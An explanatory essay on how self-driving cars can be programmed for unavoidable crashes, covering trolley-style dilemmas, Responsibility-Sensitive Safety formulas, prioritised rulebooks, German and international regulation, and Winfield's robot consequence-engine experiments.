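# Programming self-driving cars to weigh consequences before a crash, and the limits of settling moral questions in advance

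## What it means to decide a crash in advance

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and accelerates, sometimes with nobody at the wheel. Such cars already carry paying passengers, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a total of well over 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Most of those miles raise no obvious moral question, but in the last second or two before a crash, the software may still have some control over whom the car hits and how hard. Engineers can try to settle those choices beforehand. They can also try to build in a step that forecasts the results of each available action and judges them before the car acts, but it is much less clear what such a step could do.

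Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, gives an example that makes the problem concrete. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, puts an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. The car has three ways to go:

- **A.** Veer left and off the bridge. This guarantees a severe crash, but no other vehicle is in it.
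- **B.** Hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles.
- **C.** Try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody gets hurt. It has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and if it stays where it is, the two vehicles clip each other off-centre, which is more dangerous for the people inside than a full frontal hit.

The car can only predict these outcomes, and the options differ in who bears the harm as well as in how much there is. Option A puts all of the harm on the people in the car, while Option B spreads it between them and the people on the bus. Goodall asks whether it should matter if the bus is empty, has one passenger or three, or is carrying children, and he doubts that ethics as a field has an agreed answer.

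A human driver on that bridge would decide there and then, whereas an automated car responds to its sensor readings using logic that, as Goodall stresses, somebody developed and coded months or years earlier. Engineers fix in advance the procedure that turns a situation into an action, but nobody at the company needs to have thought about a bus on a bridge. Similarly, a chess program chooses moves in positions its programmers never saw, using code they finished long before the game.

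Goodall counts this as a major disadvantage of automated cars. It also has an upside, since the human driver on the bridge has perhaps a second to react, is frightened, and will probably act on reflex. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin points out that a startled driver who swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family will probably not be prosecuted, because the driver did not plan it. Programmers and manufacturers do not have that excuse. Lin argues that if a programmer's settings lead to deaths, the programmer either intended them, which could look like premeditated homicide, or never noticed the possibility, which could look like gross negligence. That argument seems too quick, because a programmer may foresee that some people will die under every available setting and pick the one with the fewest deaths, which is neither murder nor carelessness.

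The debate is fairly young. Goodall adapted the bus from a *New Yorker* blog post that the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in November 2012. In October 2013, Lin argued in *The Atlantic*'s *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* that programmers must tell a car how to act in every foreseeable scenario and give it guiding principles for the unforeseen ones. The philosopher Jason Millar added the tunnel problem in June 2014, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*. A child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel on a mountain road, and the car can either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar cared less about the right answer than about who should give it. Doctors let patients decide about chemotherapy or resuscitation, and by the same reasoning he thought drivers, rather than designers, should often choose. But a driver who picks a setting still decides before the child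 trips.

### Where values enter the software

For about two decades, engineers built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data, and the software locates the car on a map. A perception module picks out the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. The trajectory planner then generates possible paths and speeds for the car and chooses among them, and a control module turns the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

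Values can enter the software early, through the choice of what it distinguishes. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision. A car that could estimate ages from faces could use that fact. Goodall thinks many people would find this disturbing, but a designer who leaves age out is also making a moral choice.

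Prediction is mostly factual, but it cannot by itself determine what a car should do. Goodall's later paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), describes hypothetical software that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that no vehicle is in the car's blind spot. To decide whether the car should change lanes, someone also has to say how bad it would be to hit her and how bad it would be to hit a car in the next lane.

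That happens in the planner, which contains most of the moral content. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could edge into the left lane for a better look, and the table lists what could go wrong, with a magnitude and a probability for each event. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, and colliding with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000. Hitting the pedestrian adds only half as much to the total penalty as hitting the vehicle, because the table treats it as a tenth as likely. These numbers are illustrations, and Google may never have used them. But no measurement could show that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle.

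That example involves no emergency. Goodall finds the same kind of choice in how much room a car gives a pedestrian, how closely it follows the car ahead, and where it sits in its lane. In another patent, a car on a freeway between a large truck and a small car shifts toward the small car because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, this would cause slightly more crashes for drivers of small cars and slightly fewer for truck drivers, without anyone having asked either group. Control is the one stage where a moral choice is hard to find, because the choice has already been made in planning.

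Self-driving systems no longer all use the modular chain. By 2024 or 2025, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the industry had turned decisively to end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one large neural network to go from sensor data to driving. Tesla's 2024 version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with such a network. Waymo's commercial fleet also runs on a model trained end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The label can mislead because these systems keep plenty of internal structure, as Cui (2026) notes in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They share a training method that aims every part at the final driving behaviour.

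So Goodall's "coded" should now read "coded or trained". Typically, the network first learns to imitate good human drivers, and then engineers refine it, often in simulation, by rewarding things like wider safety margins. Developers now build in values by choosing which drivers the network copies and which behaviour to reward. The claim that the decision is made before the crash still holds fairly well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which the company retrains its driving model, tests it in simulation, and puts the new version on the road only after a safety review. The procedure doesn't change between updates, but there may no longer be a line of code that contains the company's decision about the bus.

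Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its learned model proposes. The company presents this layer as a safety measure and makes no moral claims for it, but it shows that a deployed car can include a second step between proposing an action and taking it.

### Why a perfect car would still crash

A car can reach a state in which it can no longer avoid a crash, so engineers cannot escape the subject by building cars that never crash. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004), a robotics paper, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, no matter what path the robot follows. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives a simple example, a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall.

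The faster a car is travelling, the more situations there are in which it cannot avoid a crash, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. According to Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. If the car brakes at a steady rate, it travels roughly 42 metres in those three seconds. If something blocks the road closer than that and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it, however good its software.

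A safe car would therefore have to avoid such states altogether, which would require knowing what everyone else is about to do. Fraichard, writing later about self-driving cars, describes two ways to handle this uncertainty. The software can assume that each road user might go anywhere it physically could, but the area to avoid then grows the further ahead the software forecasts, until it covers the whole road and no safe path remains. Or the software can use probabilities, as most if not all self-driving cars do, which reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee safety. As a compromise, Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee that engineers can meet, which is that the car will be at rest if a collision happens. If every moving thing on the road met this guarantee, there would be no collisions.

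Goodall gives the example of a car waiting at a red light, boxed in on all sides, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Something very close to this happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another of the cars died. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported it as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. On 16 November 2026, a speeding driver in Phoenix hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

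Some people in the industry disagree, including David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), he calls the car that must choose who lives and who dies a myth, because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The stopped Waymos show that he is wrong about crashes, but he may be closer to the truth about choices, since neither report suggests that the stationary cars could have traded one person's injury for another's. Dilemma cases are a much narrower class than unavoidable crashes, because every available action must be likely to injure someone and the actions must differ in whom they injure. The nearest recent match to the bus on the bridge comes from Los Angeles, where in September 2026 an SUV crossed three lanes toward an oncoming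 Waymo. The Waymo began to slow and the SUV hit it head-on, according to Waymo's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. That is roughly option B, but a car that simply braked in its lane without comparing consequences would do the same.

### Rules, consequences and two readings of the check

Consequentialism, a theory in moral philosophy, holds that the right action is the one with the best results. In a crash this usually means the least total harm, so a consequentialist designer would have the software compare the expected injuries from A, B and C.

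Deontology judges an action by whether it respects duties and prohibitions, even when breaking one would produce a better overall outcome. A deontological designer might forbid the car from ever steering toward someone who was not already in its path.

The two views conflict in the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would pull the switch but refuse to push a large man in front of the trolley to save the same five, so they must care about more than the number of deaths.

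In software, a fixed rule ties a type of situation to an action or a prohibition, without comparing outcomes at the time. "If something blocks the lane, brake and stay in the lane" is a fixed rule, and on the bridge it selects option B regardless of who is on the bus. In a reflective consequence check, the software predicts the outcome of each option, judges those outcomes morally, and may overrule the action it would otherwise take. On the bridge it would forecast all three options and might replace B with C if it estimated a high enough chance of the bus swinging back. Goodall sketches the comparison as a sum of severities, each weighted by its probability.

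A second distinction concerns who does the moral reasoning, and when. In design-time deliberation, people do the reasoning before the car is on the road and store it in the software. In run-time deliberation, the vehicle itself does the reasoning while driving. Fixed rules come from design-time deliberation, and consequence checks usually depend on it too, because they need a standard for judging outcomes, which people set at design time.

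The question of whether a programmer can include such a check therefore has two answers. On the weak reading, the check ranks predicted outcomes by values that people set beforehand. In a case from Lin, a car waits at an intersection while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car follows a rule to dodge rear-end collisions whenever the way is clear, so it moves off to the right, and the truck hits the children. Even a weak check could catch this mistake, provided it also predicts the truck's path after the car moves. It needs no new values, because injury to children was already on its list of bad outcomes.

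On the strong reading, the check can also notice moral considerations that nobody gave it and revise its values in response. Suppose the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. A check that minimises injury would steer into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Lin and Goodall both object that this punishes people for being careful. Engineers can change the score in response, which improves the check but leaves it a weak one. A strong check would have to come up with the objection by itself, on the road, and act on it.

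The weak check is possible in principle, and the open questions are how good its forecasts and scores are and whether there is time to use them. The strong check faces the problem of codifiability, which is whether a finite set of rules or a formula can capture correct moral judgement. If one can, people could in principle write it down beforehand, and the car would never need to revise anything. Otherwise, it is unclear what engineers would be building as the strong check, though they might try to train it rather than write it.

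In real systems, the distinction between deciding in advance and deciding at run time can be slightly less clear. Waymo's software includes a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if no engineer wrote a rule about fires. The software recognises the new situation at run time, but the value behind its response, that people should stay away from danger, was already in place, so this is at most a weak check.

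## Fixed rules for crashes, in software and in law

The simplest fixed rule for a crash is to brake hard and not steer if something blocks the lane. Engineers usually make this the fallback, the action a car takes when no other rule applies. The software only has to detect that something is in the way, not what it is, what is in the next lane, or whom a swerve might hit. Braking also lowers the speed of almost any collision.

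The instruction doesn't help a car that is already too close to the one in front, so engineers also need a rule about distance. The best-known one is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, all of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a model they could prove things about because they thought the alternative, driving test miles until the statistics showed that a car was safe, was hopeless. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours. They assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show it, then start again after any change to the planning software. By the end of 2025, Waymo had reported less than one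 per cent of that distance in driverless miles.

RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce it to five rules. A driver should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way, and should take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

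### The safe following distance

The rule about the car in front yields a formula. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let $\rho$ be the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating, at a rate of at most $a$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $B$. The smallest safe gap is then

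$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero, if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 m before braking, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. The cars cover that distance in about two seconds, which is close to the gap driving instructors teach. Most of the gap allows for the possibility that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s². If it were certain to brake at 8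 m/s² as well, 12.8 m would be enough.

The formula guarantees that the rear car never hits the car in front if it always brakes at the required rate when the gap becomes unsafe. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. If every driver kept to the full set of rules, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently checks part of this by formalising RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proving that cars travelling in line don't collide.

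The guarantee depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in five metres less, and a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 23 km/h. Engineers could allow for harder braking, but if they assumed that every car ahead could stop instantly, the gap would grow to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think normal traffic could not flow that way, and they want regulators to choose the numbers. The choice is not purely technical, because whoever sets $B$ at 8 rather than 10 is deciding how much bad luck a careful driver has to prepare for. The proof also assumes that the car has accurate measurements of the other car's position and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately.

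Later researchers have mostly accepted RSS as a baseline but criticized how well it fits particular situations. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and intentionally conservative, since it flags many moments as unsafe when the car could still physically avoid a crash. According to *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), people can inspect the assumptions of explicit formulas like RSS, but how well a formula suits a situation depends on the road layout, the model of motion and the chosen parameters.

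RSS can also be applied to Goodall's bridge. When two vehicles approach each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If the bus doesn't brake as required, the car must take evasive action, but only if the manoeuvre would avoid a collision were the bus to continue as it is. Squeezing past on the right fails that test, because it works only if the bus swings back. The car is left braking in its lane, and RSS offers no further guidance because its definitions don't cover how badly anyone would be injured. It does hold the bus driver responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this leaves out the philosophical notion of responsibility. The objection seems right, though RSS's answer might be enough for an insurer.

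### Hard constraints, costs and ranked rules

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. The neighbouring lane is empty, but a double solid line separates it from the car's lane. The car cannot obey both the rule against crossing the line and the rule against hitting things.

Engineers can write a rule as a hard constraint, so that the trajectory planner rejects every path that breaks it. If the double line is a hard constraint, this car drives into the obstacle. Engineers can also write the rule as a cost, a penalty that the planner adds to a path's score and weighs against everything else. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) reports that Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton of Stanford University argued for costs. They observed that human drivers seem to treat most traffic laws as costs, bending them to save time. A car that never crosses the double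 line could spend miles behind a cyclist.

The trouble with costs is that everything then has a price. Say that crossing the line costs 50 points and each minute of delay costs 10. The car will cross once it expects to lose more than five minutes, which sounds sensible enough. But hitting the cyclist must have a finite cost too, so there is some small chance of hitting him that the car will accept to save a minute. (Human drivers accept such chances whenever they overtake, but they don't write down the exchange rate.)

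Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who built self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, offer something in between in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie.

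In the double-line case, the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If saving time ranks below the rule against crossing, the car won't cross just to save time, no matter how long the delay. Censi and colleagues score violations with numbers because they expect that a car will sometimes have to break a rule, and they want it to break the rule as little as possible. For a speed limit, they suggest measuring how long the car exceeds it. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down. Because these rules score predicted outcomes, a rulebook is already close to the weak reading of a reflective consequence check.

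The order of the rules can decide whom the car hits. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead of a Renault Zoe, one in each lane, both moving toward it at 1 m/s. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 m to stop and was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ahead of avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

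The second rulebook therefore accepts a faster impact to keep the car from being at fault. This trades some safety for less liability, but it can also be defended as fair. The driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, and many people would object to hitting him because of somebody else's mistake, even at a slightly lower speed. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, and Censi and colleagues don't think engineers should settle it either. They want public debate and national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

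At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. The team estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Gaps and conflicts

Even 200 rules can fail, either because they conflict or because no rule fits the situation. Goodall shows the first problem by rewriting Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics for cars: an automated vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, the law prohibits sudden braking, even to avoid a crash, because the people in the car could get whiplash, but it also prohibits *not* braking, because then they would crash. It might even keep the car in the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Asimov wrote his laws as a literary device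 to expose such flaws. A person reading the First Law assumes that a sore neck is better than a broken one, but an engineer has to program that judgment into the car.

More careful systems also run into conflicts. Where two roads merge at an angle, the proper response to a car on one road can contradict the proper response to a car on the other, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add right-of-way rules to resolve the conflict. They also leave some duties out of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to keep it consistent. For example, a basic duty to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front.

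Ranking rules by priority resolves conflicts between them, but the higher-ranked rule then takes precedence in every situation. Goodall imagines a car instructed to avoid pedestrians whatever the consequences. A pedestrian suddenly appears in a two-lane tunnel and the car can't stop in time, so it swerves into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers.

Gaps in the rules are harder to find in advance. Goodall expects cars to keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs that nobody wrote a rule for, and he calls the attempt to keep adding rules somewhat futile. The fifth rule of RSS seems to have such a gap. Its verbal version is about avoiding an accident "without causing another one", but its formal version only requires the evading car to keep to its own duties toward everyone else. In Lin's intersection example, a car moves out of the way of a pickup truck, letting it hit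 the children crossing in front. The formal condition permits this because the car's own movement threatens nobody.

A fallback rule that tells the car to brake in its lane when no other rule fits ensures that it always has something to do, but the action may be a bad one. Leaving reaction time aside, a car moving at speed $v$ can stop short of an obstacle only if the obstacle is at least $v/(2\mu g)$ seconds away at that speed, where $\mu$ measures the grip of the road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 72 km/h on a road with very good grip ($\mu = 1$), that is about one second, or 20 metres. If the obstacle is 18 metres away, the car will still hit it at roughly 25 km/h under full braking. The time a car needs to stop grows with its speed, but the time it needs to shift sideways by its own width stays about the same. So at higher speeds, there is a range of distances at which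 the car can no longer stop but can still swerve.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a car that meets a slow truck at a T-junction. In some, a hard swerve avoided the truck when emergency braking did not. But with one second left before impact and a friction coefficient ($\mu$) below 0.3, roughly that of snow or ice, no manoeuvre avoided the truck at any simulated speed.

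A story by Goodall, set in 2034, shows the moral stakes more clearly. A drunken man trips and falls in front of a driverless car, which brakes too late and kills him. The car could have swerved across the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless car instead. The family sues, and before the trial its lawyer asks the car's lead software designer under oath why the car didn't swerve. It would be a poor answer for the designer to say that the car was following its fallback rule.

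Still, a real car could rarely confirm that the other vehicle was empty or that no cyclist was next to it. Goodall notes that software might be 98% or 99.99% confident that the way is clear, and engineers have to decide beforehand how much confidence is enough. They might require more to swerve around a plastic bag than around a person. When a car has little information about what is beside it, braking in its lane is probably the best option, because swerving could endanger somebody who was otherwise safe. This fallback is weakest when the car has detected a better option. Engineers can then add a rule that lets the car swerve if its confidence that the lane it would enter is clear is high enough, but that rule will have gaps too.

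### What the law fixes in advance

Like engineers, lawmakers can fix an answer, rule some answers out, or leave the matter to somebody's judgement. Germany was the first to act when, in 2016, its transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission published 20 ethical rules the following year (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

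The Commission's eighth rule comes close to denying that anyone can decide a dilemma case beforehand. According to the rule, a choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. Such choices therefore "cannot be clearly standardized", and nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission's argument is partly legal. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides this afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and the Commission doubts that anyone can turn such verdicts into a general rule for future cases.

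The same document nevertheless sets several fixed rules. It requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, it strictly forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also says that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them.

The Ethics Commission knew that the rule about property has exceptions. An oil spill from a damaged road tanker, or damage to a large city's power grid, could injure people. The Commission kept the rule because it judged that the rule was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. That is a reasonable defence of fixed rules in general, even if they are sometimes wrong, because the alternative is a forecast that no car can make yet.

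The Commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. But it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, provided it lowers the risk equally for everyone before anybody knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. One way to reconcile the two positions is to let the car minimise deaths only among people already in danger. The Commission found this reasonable, but its members did not fully agree and asked for further study.

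In 2021, the German parliament wrote part of this into the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG), which the federal justice ministry publishes on the website Gesetze im Internet. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The provision has no rule about the number of people at risk, so the question that divided the Commission is still open.

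The Road Traffic Act also covers the double line, at least when there is no hurry. If a car could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, a person who can monitor the data, and may cross the line only if the supervisor approves. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stop safely. This amounts to a small reflective consequence check, required by German law, with its values set beforehand. None of this helps in the last second before a crash, when the car has no time to consult anyone.

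In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission was more permissive about traffic law. Its 20 recommendations, which AIhub listed in *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), include a proposal to consider revising traffic rules for safety and to investigate when automated cars might be allowed to break them. The group also recommended managing dilemmas through principles of risk distribution and shared ethical principles. That shifts attention from the rare crash to ordinary driving, where a car continually spreads small risks among other road users.

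The most recent UN rules concentrate on evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, a documented argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A parallel UN text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, and for monitoring once the cars are on the road. "Unreasonable" is open to interpretation, like the "reasonable care" that RSS tries to define, and a manufacturer could presumably argue its case with fixed rules, a consequence check or a trained network. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring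 federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning that will need refinement as the technology matures.

Britain has also chosen a general standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. In 2025, the government planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027. On roads with a double line, the Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, or a cyclist doing no more than 10 mph, if this is necessary and safe. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to write rules from the Code in a mixture of logic and plain English that both people and cars can use. The system simulates human and automated drivers and detects when they break a rule. It takes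 no input from image recognition, so engineers would still have to decide what a car's cameras must show before crossing the line counts as safe.

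## Simulating the consequences before acting: the robot experiments

Engineers can have a machine simulate each action and compare the results, rather than rank rules in advance. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) did this with a small wheeled robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Their "consequence engine" is a working example of a reflective consequence check, with a list of options, a forecast, a harm score and a time limit. It also failed in a way that a self-driving car could.

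### How the consequence engine works

A tracking system measures where everything in the arena is and which way it is moving, and the engine copies this scene into a simulator. The simulator plays out each action the robot could take next, along with the movements of the others nearby. An evaluator scores how dangerous each result would be for the robot and for the others. Once the engine has tested every action, it passes the scores to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks one. The loop then repeats with new measurements.

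The engine runs beside the controller, and the robot can drive without it. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield describes it as a governor that only inhibits bad actions. That description seems too modest, because a veto can keep a robot out of a hole but can't send it to rescue anybody. A controller heading for its own goal would never generate the detour. The 2014 robot could make rescues because its list of actions covered a whole grid of destinations and the scoring favoured moves toward anyone in danger. A safety layer in a car that only checks proposed trajectories would have the same limit as a veto.

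Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a thought experiment in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
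| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here that means turning right and bumping into her to stop her from falling, which a robot with a fixed rule against touching people would not do.

Winfield and colleagues point out how closely this matches Asimov's First Law. The values 4 and 10 also distinguish a minor injury from a fatal one, which the law does not. Oddly, the rule counts all actions as "equally safe" for the human if the human will fall in no matter what, so the robot simply looks after itself. That is probably the right result, but only if the forecast is correct.

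The time available limited how many actions the robot could consider. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the loop repeated every half second, so each round could cover 300 simulated seconds. Winfield and colleagues chose to simulate ten seconds ahead for each action, which allowed about 30 actions per round. Each action was a move to a different point on a six-by-five grid covering one square metre around the hole and the goal. The simulator ran on a laptop connected over WiFi because the robot's own computer was too weak.

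### The three trials

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. In the first trial, the robot (called A) drove alone to a goal beyond the hole and avoided the hole every time.

The second trial added a robot called H as a stand-in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, and it drove straight toward it. A set off for its goal as before. When the simulation showed H falling in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. A rescued H in every run.

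The forecasts behind those rescues were slightly wrong because the simulator modeled H as moving in a straight line at a constant speed, and a real robot drifts. But every half second the engine started over from H's measured position, so the error shrank as A got closer.

For the third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second stand-in, H2. H and H2 headed for the hole from the same distance, and A had no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

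According to Winfield, A clearly had time to save one of the robots, and the videos showed him why it often failed. A would start toward one robot, detect the danger to the other almost at once, and turn toward that one instead. By the time it stopped switching between them, it could reach neither. It succeeded as often as it did only because of noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so in some runs A detected danger to one of them first and was already on its way.

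### Why repeating the check made things worse

In the third trial, H and H2 were in equal danger, so A could reasonably head for either one. The fault was in switching between them. A kept reassessing its options without remembering its previous choice. This had corrected its aim in the second trial, but it also let A abandon a half-finished rescue in the third.

The forecast was also wrong about A's own behavior. In the simulator, A carries out one action for ten seconds, but the real A might drop that action after half a second. The prediction that H will be safe if A heads toward H is true only if A keeps going, and nothing in the engine ensured that A would.

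A might have saved more robots with a much simpler rule, which was to go to the first robot it detected in danger and ignore the other until the first was safe. The engine saved 22 of the 66 robots across the 33 runs. If the simpler rule had worked as reliably as A did in the second trial, it would have saved at least 33. Winfield and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it would still need a forecast to detect danger. But the estimate suggests that a check can forecast well and score outcomes sensibly, yet still do worse than a rule that commits to helping one robot at a time.

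The same problem appeared in other robots. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports five trials of the same dilemma with NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. In three of them, the rescuer started toward one stand-in and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". He also describes an experiment in which two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached each other head-on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, each predicted that the other would go straight, so both turned the same way at the same moment and got in each other's way, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Two cars with the same check could also do this, at speeds that leave no time to correct it.

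### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is a tie-break. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left one out, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose the rule. A commenter on Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. Sticking to the choice matters more than how the robot makes it, because a robot that tossed a new coin every half second would dither even more. The moral drawback is that any tie-break settles the dilemma at design time, whether it is a rule such as "save the nearer one" or a coin toss, though a coin toss at least gives both people the same chance.

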